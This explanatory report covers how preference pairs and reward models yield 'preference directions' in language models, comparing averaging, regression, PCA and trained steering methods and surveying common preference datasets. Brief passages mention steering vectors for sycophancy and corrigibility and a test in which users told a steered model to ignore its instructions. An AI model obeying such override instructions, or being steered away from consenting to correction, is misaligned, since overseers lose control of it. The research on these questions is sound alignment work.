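# How preference data and reward models shape the alignment directions learned from them

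## What is a preference direction, and what is it made from?

A preference direction is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) meant to point from the responses people reject towards the responses they prefer. It is found inside a language model (a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time) or inside a second model that grades such text. Alignment is the goal of making a language model behave as people intend. Developers usually pursue it by collecting comparisons between responses and retraining the model on them. A preference direction condenses such comparisons into a single vector, which researchers can add to a model as it runs or use to score and monitor text. The vector's direction depends on who made the comparisons, which responses they saw and which model turned the responses into numbers.

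### From a labelled pair to a vector

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response an annotator preferred. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training models from human feedback, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for the capital of France. One response is just "Paris". The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and has the Eiffel Tower. His imagined annotator picks the longer response, so it is labeled "chosen" and the shorter one "rejected". The label doesn't record whether the annotator liked the extra facts or just the length.

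To get numbers from the pair, a researcher runs each response through a language model and records the numbers the model computes along the way. The model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in a typical small open model, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its result to it, so an activation at any depth is the sum of the token's starting representation and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. An activation contains hundreds of numbers in small models and can contain tens of thousands in large ones.

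Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and that the longer Paris answer gives (5, 3) and the bare one (1, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives the pair difference, z, which is (4, 1). A second pair, on another topic, gives a difference of (2, −1). The average of the two differences is (3, 0). This is called the difference in means, and it is the simplest preference direction. The first number is positive in both differences, so it remains in the average, while the second cancels out. With thousands of numbers and a few hundred pairs, the hope is that differences in topic and wording also cancel out, leaving whatever separates chosen responses from rejected ones. But if annotators mostly chose the longer response, the direction will also reflect length.

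La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, computed one preference direction from 100 pairs of mathematics answers and another from 100 pairs of programming answers. They dropped the question, averaged the activations of the chosen and of the rejected responses in the middle and later layers, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added this direction to the model's activations while it generated text. This is called steering, and a direction used this way is called a steering vector. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the operation as x + αd, where x is the activation, d is the direction and α is a number that sets the strength.

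Across five models of one to eight billion parameters, the mathematics vector raised scores on a school mathematics test by an average of 14% over the unsteered model, and the programming vector raised scores on a coding test by 22%. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the whole computation took about 25 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for a standard method of retraining on preferences. The gains are probably overestimates, because La Cava and Tagarelli report results from the best settings in a grid search. They also used shortened tests with an average error of up to two percentage points, about as large as the smallest improvements (0.75 to 0.77 on mathematics for one model, 0.78 to 0.80 on coding for another).

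La Cava and Tagarelli's argument for why one vector should serve many pairs is weaker than their results. They found pairs whose chosen and rejected activations had low cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors align (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions). They took this to mean that the differences between chosen and rejected activations are mostly consistent in direction, but showing that would require comparing the differences across pairs, and they compared the two responses within each pair.

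Steering does not need general preference data. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built pairs that differed in almost nothing but the target behaviour. Each pair was one multiple-choice question, ending once with the answer letter that showed the behaviour and once with the other letter. In a 13-billion-parameter chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility (here, consenting to be changed) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had a much smaller effect, and the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 both when the vector was added (to 0.60) and when it was subtracted (to 0.56). So even closely matched pairs don't guarantee a vector that works in both directions, and ordinary preference pairs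 are much less closely matched, because they compare whole responses that differ in dozens of ways.

### Reward models and the direction in their last layer

Most preference training goes through a reward model, a model trained on preference pairs to give each response a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

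If the longer Paris answer scores −0.5 and the bare one −1.5, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that an annotator picks the longer answer is 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of −0.5 is therefore neither good nor bad by itself. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. They also add to the formula a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

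Training adjusts the reward model until the labels in the data become as probable as it can make them. Developers seldom start from nothing. They take an existing language model, the base model, and put a small linear layer on top of it, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. This layer is the reward head. It takes the final activation for the response, φ, multiplies each number in it by a weight and adds up the results, which in symbols is r = w·φ. The gap between two scores is then

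r(A) − r(B) = w·φ(A) − w·φ(B) = w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) = w·z

The list of weights w is therefore a direction in the same space as the pair difference z. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this rewriting. A pair fits the preference when z points along w and contradicts it when z points the other way.

In the two-number example, w = (0.5, −1) gives exactly the scores above and also ranks the second pair correctly, with a gap of 2. But the difference in means, (3, 0), ranks both pairs correctly too, and the cosine similarity between the two directions is about 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees. Two pairs therefore don't determine a single direction, and real data can constrain the choice even less. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so with 100 pairs in general position, some direction will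 rank every pair correctly even if the labels came from coin tosses. A direction therefore has to be tested on pairs that weren't used to compute it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model.

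### Where directions live and what people use them for

In activation space, as in the Paris example, a direction can be used for both steering and monitoring. To monitor, a developer measures how far each activation extends along the direction, without intervening in the model. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes using the same direction to classify activations by projecting them onto it and to steer the model by adding it to them. However, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fits its classifier to activations averaged over a whole response, while steering acts on one token at a time, so separating the averages well doesn't guarantee good steering.

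A direction in the reward head scores responses, and those scores can be used to rank candidates or as the signal for further training. The direction can also be split up for personalisation. Luo and colleagues took the pair differences from a large preference dataset and extracted many mutually perpendicular directions, each of which can serve as a reward head. They then represent a new user's preference as a weighted mixture of these heads, fitting the weights to a few of that user's own comparisons. On one small reward model, a conventional single head picked the more user-friendly response 51% of the time, while the best of the top 100 extracted heads did so 80% of the time. The 80% figure is inflated because the best head was chosen from 100 on a test category with just over 80 examples. But by a rough calculation, the best of 100 heads that were only guessing would rarely exceed 70%,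 so the conventional head had evidently missed something in the data.

Some datasets grade responses on named qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and completeness, and a reward model trained on them gives several scores instead of one. A preference direction is then a set of weights on those scores, say 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for helpfulness, which anyone can read or change. The weights can only cover qualities that someone thought to name. Luo and colleagues note that detailed human grades are expensive and that grades from a language model can introduce biases of their own.

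The last place is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which stay fixed while the model runs. Subtracting the weights before DPO from the weights after it also gives a vector, which stores the preference as a lasting change to the model. Activation directions can also be built into the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, computed activation differences from preference data, then trained a small set of extra weights to reproduce the shift, which removed the need to add a vector each time the model ran.

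A direction found in one of these places can't be transferred directly to another, or to another model, even one of the same size. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore have no meaning outside their own model, and a cosine similarity between directions from two separately trained models is uninformative unless someone has first mapped one space onto the other. To interpret a direction within one model, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features, many of which people can name.

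### How the methods came together

Research on reward models learned from human preferences is older than research on steering. Christiano and colleagues had people compare video clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and trained a reward model on the answers. Others applied the method to language models, where it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and DPO shortened the process in 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner and colleagues (2023) made steering vectors from as few as two prompts. In December 2023, Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of contrasts instead of one to reduce noise. The same month, Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches by taking activation differences from preference data, although their method required training the model on the preferences first. La Cava and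 Tagarelli call their study the first to use residual stream directions for preference alignment, which is fair only if one excludes methods that require training.

### The choices behind a direction

All of these methods assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which researchers have reported this. "What people prefer" is a much broader concept than any of those. Lambert says a reward model reduces many things to one number, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, and the annotator's culture and interface. Whoever computes a preference direction decides, often without much thought, which of these it includes.

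These decisions include whose labels to use, how to record them, and which base model to build the reward model on. Some annotators use an eight-point scale, but almost everyone reduces their ratings to chosen and rejected before training, which discards the strength of each preference. A different base model gives the head a different φ.

The pairs probably need the most scrutiny. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) sought a direction for favouring long-term over immediate outcomes. In one of its sets of pairs, the long-term options contained explicit time words. A vector from those pairs would have partly encoded vocabulary, so the paper used 300 pairs without such words to build its vector. General preference datasets rarely allow that kind of control.

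*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) separates the choice of which texts and token positions supply the activations from the choice of rule that turns those activations into a vector. Researchers tend to make these choices together. One rule is averaging. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* instead takes its direction from the weights of a logistic regression classifier fitted to tell the two groups of responses apart. The two rules can produce different vectors from the same activations.

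## How is a direction computed from preference pairs, and when do the methods disagree?

Averaging and regression both start from the pair difference z. Averaging gives the difference in means, m = E[z], where E[·] is the average over the data. Regression also depends on how the components of z vary together, which causes most disagreements between the two methods. Other methods adjust the vector until the model's output changes in the intended way.

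### From averaging to regression

Under the Bradley–Terry model a recorded label has probability sigmoid(w·z), and regression looks for the weights w that make the labels most probable. If some direction ranks every pair correctly, as happens easily when pairs are few, larger weights always fit better and the search never ends. Researchers therefore usually subtract a penalty for large weights. Luo and colleagues write the result as

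J(w) = E[log sigmoid(w·z)] − λ|w|²

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, a small change in w no longer improves J, which gives

E[(1 − sigmoid(w·z)) z] = 2λw

The left side is again an average of pair differences, but now the pairs have different weights. A pair has a weight of 0.05 if the model gives its label a probability of 95%, and a weight of almost 1 if the model gives its label a probability near zero. Penalised regression is therefore a difference in means that gives more weight to the hard pairs, including some that annotators mislabelled.

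This equation has no tidy solution, but a straight line approximates the sigmoid well near zero: sigmoid(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4. Putting that in gives ½m − ¼E[zzᵀ]w = 2λw, and solving for w gives

w = (½E[zzᵀ] + 4λI)⁻¹ m

Here E[zzᵀ] is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of the i-th and j-th numbers in z. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and the superscript −1 marks the inverse. The formula is a first-order approximation that gets worse as predicted probabilities move towards 0 or 1.

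With a strong penalty, 4λI dominates the other term and w is close to m/(4λ), which is the difference in means scaled down. With a weak penalty, w is close to 2E[zzᵀ]⁻¹m. If two features tend to rise together, the inverse subtracts from each feature's average the part that the other accounts for. λ therefore sets where the result falls between the two methods. They give the same direction (to first order) when the features vary independently and by equal amounts, because E[zzᵀ] is then a multiple of I.

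Without a penalty, the data don't always determine a single direction. With 100 pairs and 4,096 numbers per activation, there are at least 3,996 dimensions in which no pair differs, so E[zzᵀ] has no inverse. Choosing among the equally good answers then requires a penalty or some other rule.

### A worked example with correctness and length

Suppose each response is described by only two numbers, correctness and length, and the two responses in every pair differ by one unit in each. Suppose also that annotators favor both correctness and length, picking the correct answer 90% of the time when it is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter.

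In pairs whose correct answer is longer, z is (1, 1) if annotators pick the correct answer and (−1, −1) if they don't, so its average is 0.9 × (1, 1) + 0.1 × (−1, −1) = (0.8, 0.8). In pairs whose correct answer is shorter, z is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and its average is (0.2, −0.2). The difference in means is the average of these two vectors, weighted by the share of each kind of pair in the dataset.

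Exact regression without a penalty must match both percentages, so the two weights must add up to log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and the first minus the second must equal log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The only solution is (1.30, 0.90), regardless of the mix of pairs. Angles in the table are relative to the correctness axis, so a direction at 0° would put no weight on length.

| Share of pairs whose correct answer is longer | Difference in means | First-order formula, no penalty | Exact regression |
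|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.50, 0.30), 31° | (1.00, 0.60), 31° | (1.30, 0.90), 35° |
| 90% | (0.74, 0.70), 43° | (1.00, 0.60), 31° | (1.30, 0.90), 35° |
| 100% | (0.80, 0.80), 45° | no unique answer | no unique answer |

Between the first row and the second, the difference in means turns 12° towards length, although the annotators' tastes haven't changed. The regression direction doesn't change. It still gives length a substantial weight, which is correct because these annotators do favour longer answers. Regression can remove the effect of a correlation in the data, but it can't remove a preference the annotators actually have, even if someone wishes they didn't have it.

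In the last row, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of (2.20, 0), which mean that annotators care only about correctness, fit exactly as well as (0, 2.20), which mean that they care only about length. A very small penalty would select (1.10, 1.10), the shortest vector that fits, but that result comes from the penalty and isn't evidence about the annotators. No method can separate the two features without pairs in which the correct answer is shorter.

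Even a modest penalty can undo much of the correction in the second row. By the first-order formula, λ = 0.025 gives (0.82, 0.62), an angle of 37°, and λ = 0.25 gives 42°, which is almost the angle of the difference in means. The pairs that distinguish correctness from length are rare, so the penalty outweighs their contribution first.

The difference in means keeps the confound that regression removes, but it is less noisy when there are few pairs. In 100 pairs mixed as in the second row, only ten have a shorter correct answer, and the gap of 0.41 between the two regression weights depends entirely on those ten. The gap has a standard error of about 0.65, so a researcher couldn't tell which weight is larger. The two entries of the difference in means have standard errors of about 0.07.

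The angles also depend on the units. If length is counted in units a tenth the size, every length difference becomes ten times larger. The difference in means in the second row becomes (0.74, 7.0), which is 84° from the correctness axis, and the regression weights become (1.30, 0.09), which is only 4° from it. The same effect occurs inside a language model, where nobody chooses the units, because some activations vary far more than others. The difference in means is large for activations that differ a lot on average between preferred and rejected responses. Unpenalised regression weights tend to be small for those activations, because each weight is the change in score per unit.

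This suggests using the two vectors for different purposes. The regression weights are the natural choice for scoring new responses, since they are fit directly to the annotators' choices. The choice for steering is less clear. Adding the difference in means moves an activation the way chosen responses typically differ from rejected ones, including their extra length. Adding the regression weights raises the score the most for a given step size, but may move the activation in a direction along which real responses don't vary.

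### Does principal component analysis find a preference?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Applied to pair differences z, it returns the eigenvectors of E[zzᵀ], the directions this matrix stretches without turning. The first principal component is the one it stretches most. Luo and colleagues apply PCA to their pair differences and support the method by arguing that preference learning itself leads to an eigenvector.

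They assume that the pair differences average to zero, and say that normalisation can ensure it. Then they approximate 1 − sigmoid(x) as ½ + cx, where c is "a constant" to which they give no value. With E[z] = 0 the ½ drops out, and the condition for the best weights becomes

cE[zzᵀ]w = 2λw

So w appears to be an eigenvector of E[zzᵀ], stretched by a factor of 2λ/c.

This report adds the following check, which isn't in their paper. Because 1 − sigmoid(x) falls as x rises, c is negative, and its value at zero is −1/4, so the equation becomes E[zzᵀ]w = −8λw. Multiplying both sides by w gives E[(w·z)²] = −8λ|w|². The left side is an average of squares and can't be negative, while the right side can't be positive, so w = 0. This result doesn't depend on the approximation. The curve log sigmoid(x) bends downwards everywhere, so when w·z averages to zero, the average of log sigmoid(w·z) can't exceed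 its value at zero, log ½, which weights of zero already reach. Subtracting the mean from the pair differences therefore removes what the regression would have found.

Luo and colleagues also state the problem with w fixed at length 1, which rules out w = 0. Under that constraint, the eigenvectors do satisfy the equation to first order. But for small x = w·z, log sigmoid(x) ≈ −log 2 + x/2 − x²/8. When x has a mean of zero, only the average of the last term depends on w, and it is largest when w·z varies least. The best unit vector would therefore be the last principal component, not the first.

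A simpler objection is that the first principal component doesn't depend on which answer annotators preferred. Reversing every label in the dataset turns each z into −z, which reverses the difference in means and the regression weights but leaves E[zzᵀ] unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. In the example with 90% of pairs favouring a longer correct answer, the first principal component lies at 45°, midway between correctness and length. It would lie there even if annotators preferred wrong answers or chose at random. In the evenly mixed dataset, E[zzᵀ] is the identity matrix, so no direction stands out. Subtracting the mean from that dataset first makes the top component perpendicular to the difference in means.

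PCA therefore finds how responses vary rather than the direction people prefer. Without centring, its result can be close to the preference direction when the mean of z is large compared with the spread around it, because the mean then dominates E[zzᵀ]. Closely matched pairs might meet this condition, but ordinary preference pairs are less likely to.

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to get a vector that separates good answers from bad ones. The first takes the mean m of the differences z between good and bad representations. The second, PCA, takes the unit vector v with the largest average of (v·z)². The difference in means has at least a weak guarantee, because m·z averages to |m|², which is positive whenever m isn't zero. PCA has no such guarantee, because the square discards the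 sign of v·z.

Luo and colleagues write that their claim doesn't imply a direct equivalence, and that one has to consider both w and −w because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. Their method doesn't depend on the derivation, because it uses labels again to weight each component by exp(−loss) on a user's own comparisons. These weights are always positive, so the mixture can reduce the influence of a component that points the wrong way but can't reverse it unless the list also includes its negative. Experiments are needed to show whether the resulting heads predict preferences well.

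### Training the vector on the model's output

All of these estimators summarise activations from supplied text. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that such activations can misrepresent what the model would do. Its example comes from contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, which takes activations at the answer letter of multiple-choice questions. In one question, a prospector who has found buried gold asks whether to keep it secretly or tell the authorities. Cao and colleagues appended the letter for keeping the gold, added the wealth-seeking vector, and let a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model continue. The model declined to recommend keeping the gold and wrote about integrity and honesty instead. It didn't act on the letter in its prompt, so the activation at that letter may not represent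 wealth-seeking at all. This is a single example, but it shows a real difference between reading a text and being disposed to write it.

Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), uses whole responses and leaves the model frozen. The only thing that changes in training is the vector v, which starts at zero and goes into the activations at one layer. Call the gain of a response the amount by which adding v raises its log-probability. BiPO then minimises

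−E[log sigmoid(β × (gain of chosen − gain of rejected))]

where β limits how far the vector moves the model from its original behaviour. This is the DPO loss with a vector in place of the model's weights. The "bi-directional" part is a coin toss at each step. Half the time training subtracts v instead of adding it, and the rejected response then has to gain on the chosen one. The aim is a vector whose negative produces the opposite behaviour, something that the sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues failed to do.

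Under plain gradient descent, BiPO's first step is also a difference in means, but of gradients instead of activations. At v = 0 both gains are zero, so every pair counts equally. Each pair contributes the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the activation, minus the same gradient for the rejected response, and the step moves v along the average of these differences. The coin toss doesn't affect this step because its two minus signs cancel. Later steps move away from this average as pairs that v already fits lose weight.

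Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that BiPO fails when the original model finds the target behaviour very unlikely, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. This could happen because the loss rewards improvement over the starting point. In an invented case, the chosen response starts 60 units of log-probability behind the rejected one, and the vector closes half the gap. With β = 0.1, the value Wu and colleagues give, the sigmoid is already at 0.95, so the gradient is small even though the rejected response is still e³⁰ times as probable.

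Their own objective, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the two responses under the steered model directly. Writing c for the response that contains the target concept and r for the ordinary one, its score for adding the vector is

Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / length of c) × log p(c) − (1 / length of r) × log p(r)

with both probabilities taken from the steered model. Dividing by length stops long responses from losing merely because they contain more tokens. The factor β⁺ equals the original model's log-probability of r minus that of c, or 1 if that is larger, so training pushes harder on responses that the original model finds improbable. (The method is "reference-free" only in a loose sense, since computing β⁺ takes the original model's probabilities.) A mirror-image score, Δ⁻, covers removal of the concept. There, instead of subtracting the vector, RePS deletes whatever positive component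 the activation has along it, and r has to win. The loss is −E[log sigmoid(Δ⁺) + log sigmoid(Δ⁻)].

Wu and colleagues tested the objectives on AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts come from sparse-autoencoder features. Each concept had 72 training pairs, and GPT-4o mini wrote the responses that contained the concept. A language model then gave each steered answer to a new instruction three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero. The table gives the results for single vectors on Google's Gemma models, with prompting for comparison. Wu and colleagues took the difference-in-means figures from the original AxBench paper.

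| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Plain likelihood of c | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

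RePS scores between two and a half and four times as high as the difference in means. Most of this gain seems to come from training on outputs with careful tuning, which includes varying the vector's strength during training, rather than from the preference objective. The plain-likelihood vector is trained only to raise the probability of text containing the concept, without comparing responses, yet RePS outscores it by only 7% to 14% on the Gemma 2 models and 1% to 3% on the larger ones. BiPO also trains on preferences through the model's output, and it does worse than the difference in means in three of the four settings.

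The comparison with BiPO may also be a little unfair. Cao and colleagues multiply v by either −1 or +1, whereas Wu and colleagues describe drawing the coefficient from the range between −1 and +1. If their code follows that description, Wu and colleagues trained their BiPO vectors mostly at reduced strength.

The bigger caveat for preference directions is that AxBench pairs contrast a response that mentions a concept, such as apple trees, with one that doesn't, rather than a preferred response with a rejected one. In ordinary preference data both responses are usually plausible answers, so the handicap that Wu and colleagues attribute to BiPO should matter less there. The table ranks objectives by how well they insert unusual concepts, and the ranking could well change on human comparisons.

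Training vectors to suppress concepts also has mixed results. When Wu and colleagues used their vectors for suppression, RePS beat plain likelihood on the two Gemma 3 models (1.031 against 0.940 on the 27-billion-parameter one) but scored slightly lower in all four Gemma 2 settings. A vector can therefore suppress a concept even if its objective didn't train it to. Prompting suppressed concepts better than either kind of vector, except when users told the model to ignore its instructions. In that test, which used 20 concepts defined by rules, the RePS vector scored 0.734 on the largest model, while an instruction placed before the user's message scored 0.275.

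### One text under two conditions

In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF), which compares activations for the same text under two conditions rather than for two different texts. In one version, a single model learns from preference data to write good responses under one instruction and bad ones under another. The researchers then run the same question and response through it with each instruction and subtract the activations token by token. In the other version, they train one copy of the model on chosen responses and a second copy on rejected ones, then subtract one copy's activations from the other's.

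Because RAHF compares activations on identical text under two instructions, the text's length and topic can't directly affect the difference, but they can still affect it through training. If the chosen responses in the training data are longer, the model learns to treat length as part of what makes a response good, and its activations under the two instructions may differ accordingly.

Each token of each response has its own difference, so the result isn't a single direction either. RAHF then trains a small adapter so that the model's activations match the original ones plus α times that difference. Liu and colleagues applied this to a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences labelled by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the single-model version won 87.4% of comparisons, the two-model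 version 87.0% and DPO 83.7%. When human judges compared the single-model version with DPO, they preferred the single-model version in 41% of cases and DPO in 21%, and called the rest ties.

The margin over DPO is believable, unlike the one over reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning baseline won only 44.7% on AlpacaEval, far below the 73.5% from simply training on the chosen responses, which suggests that something went wrong in the tuning. A more informative result comes from an ablation that skipped the initial preference training and took activation differences straight from the model, which gave worse results on both chat benchmarks. In this 2023 set-up, at least, the model had to learn the preference before its activations offered a good contrast. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two-model version does worse because the two copies drift apart in training, so subtracting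 one's activations from the other's also captures that drift.

### How preference training resembles steering

If DPO and steering vectors can learn from the same pairs, DPO might itself be a kind of steering. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, start from an exact identity. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation h with a fixed output vector for that token, then turns the scores into probabilities. For two candidate tokens after the same prompt, the normalising term cancels, and

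log p(preferred) − log p(dispreferred) = h·(e₁ − e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the two output vectors. The activation change that most widens the gap is therefore a move along e₁ − e₂, whatever the prompt. Adding α(e₁ − e₂) to h widens it by exactly α|e₁ − e₂|².

The identity holds for one pair of tokens. A different preference pair contrasts different tokens, so its e₁ − e₂ also differs, and for whole responses the identity is exact only where they first diverge. Jafari and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't imply a common direction across examples. Their stronger claim, that DPO shifts all activations by roughly the same vector, relies on a local approximation from *D-STEER* (Raina et al., 2025).

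DPO changes weights rather than activations, and a second identity connects the two. Most of a language model's parts contain linear layers, which turn an input activation h into Mh + b, where M is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector called the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that adding a steering vector at such a layer is the same as changing b. Ordinary retraining can also change M, which makes the resulting shift depend on the input.

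One gradient step can be worked out from this. Let hᵢ be the layer's input at the i-th training token, and gᵢ the change in its output that would reduce the preference loss fastest. A step of size η on the bias adds η times the sum of the gᵢ to every later output, and that is steering with a fixed vector. A step on M shifts the output for a new input h by

η × sum of (hᵢ·h) gᵢ

This is also steering, but with a mixture of directions, each weighted by how much the new input resembles the training input it came from. The mixture reduces to one fixed direction if the gᵢ are nearly parallel, or if new inputs resemble all the training inputs about equally. Neither condition is likely across a broad preference dataset. DPO also takes many such steps, in many layers at once, so a single vector can only approximate its effect.

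The approximation seems reasonable for small changes. Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors (including differences in means), small adapters and directly altered weights on two models, with seven and nine billion parameters. They varied the strength of each method and tracked the log-odds of a response showing the target trait over one showing its opposite. For every method, the log-odds rose roughly linearly at low strength, then flattened out. A second measure, which they call utility, peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides. Utility is a narrow measure of competence, though, because they compute it from the combined probability of the two prepared responses, so a model that wrote a third, equally good answer would score badly.

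Wolf and colleagues derive a similar pattern from theory. They assume that the injected vectors shift the final activation in a direction that separates good answers from bad ones by some margin. Under this assumption, the probability of a good answer minus that of a bad one has a lower bound that at first rises in proportion to the vector's size. The probability of answering unrelated questions correctly falls with the square of the size. Weak steering therefore favors good answers over bad ones more than it reduces accuracy on unrelated questions.

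A badly estimated direction does more damage to other answers for the same effect. If a confound halves the margin, the vector has to be twice as large, which roughly quadruples the damage. A large margin isn't guaranteed, either. Wolf and colleagues estimate the rate of improvement per unit of vector size at anywhere from 0.1 to 3. For a model that gives good answers a quarter of the time, their formula guarantees good answers half the time only at a vector size of 5.5 if the rate is the lowest in that range, or 0.18 if it is the highest.

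A single vector is more limited when the preference depends on the prompt. Suppose half the pairs favor short answers to factual questions and the other half favor long answers to requests for a tutorial, by the same margin. The length differences then average to zero, and regression on them also gives length no weight, even though everyone in the data cares about length. Jafari and colleagues designed MetaSteer for such cases. It trains a small adapter with DPO on pairs from many concepts. The adapter changes how the model's attention layers combine information from earlier tokens, so the shift in activations varies with the context.

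A comparison across 150 concepts and six models measured the cosine similarity between the average shift that MetaSteer produced and the fixed vector from contrastive activation addition. The two agreed most on concepts that change a response throughout, such as its language or output format. They agreed less on concepts like the framing of an argument, where the right change depends on what the text has already said. A low cosine similarity shows only that MetaSteer and this vector disagree, and another fixed vector might have matched better. Still, if the pattern holds for preferences, a fixed direction should capture a preference for bullet points more faithfully than a preference for good reasoning.

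## What can the common preference datasets teach?

The choice between averaging and regression matters only for differences that the pairs contain. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, no method can determine whether annotators value politeness. Researchers tend to reuse a few public datasets, which differ in who the annotators were, what questions they answered, and where the responses came from.

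### Who judged what

Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dates from 2022 and remains a standard choice. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, counts more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two replies at every turn. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked them to choose the more helpful and honest reply in one part of the project and the more harmful reply in the other, where workers tried to provoke bad behaviour. The team mostly left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" to the workers' intuition.

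Early in the project, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with links that didn't work, so a direction learned from these pairs may partly reward looking well informed.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each participant to have two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and participants rated each answer on a slider. The models were told to stay within 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. In later turns, participants rated two responses from the model they had rated highest in the opening turn. These responses were more alike than the opening ones,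 and their ratings were closer together.

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, relies on volunteers and gives them no grading rubric. Visitors type any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The platform chooses the models and changes how it samples them as models come and go (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026), so the differences that voters judge also change from one data release to the next. By 2025 the site had collected over three million votes (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025), though the releases that researchers train on are much smaller.

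The Stanford Human Preferences datasets pair two comments under the same Reddit post and treat the one with more upvotes as chosen, although nobody asked the voters which was more helpful. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the instructions for an AI judge on this task include a warning that people often upvote a response for being interesting or entertaining.

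*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset. The researchers hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each opening prompt, annotators saw one default response from a Llama model and three responses that a model wrote together after being instructed to represent diverse values.

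The remaining datasets in the table differ from a simple human choice between two answers. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and Chiang and colleagues class the dataset as a synthetic approximation of human preferences. HelpSteer2 contains grades on named qualities. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Skywork's 80,000 pairs were selected from existing public datasets, so they reflect whatever those datasets measured.

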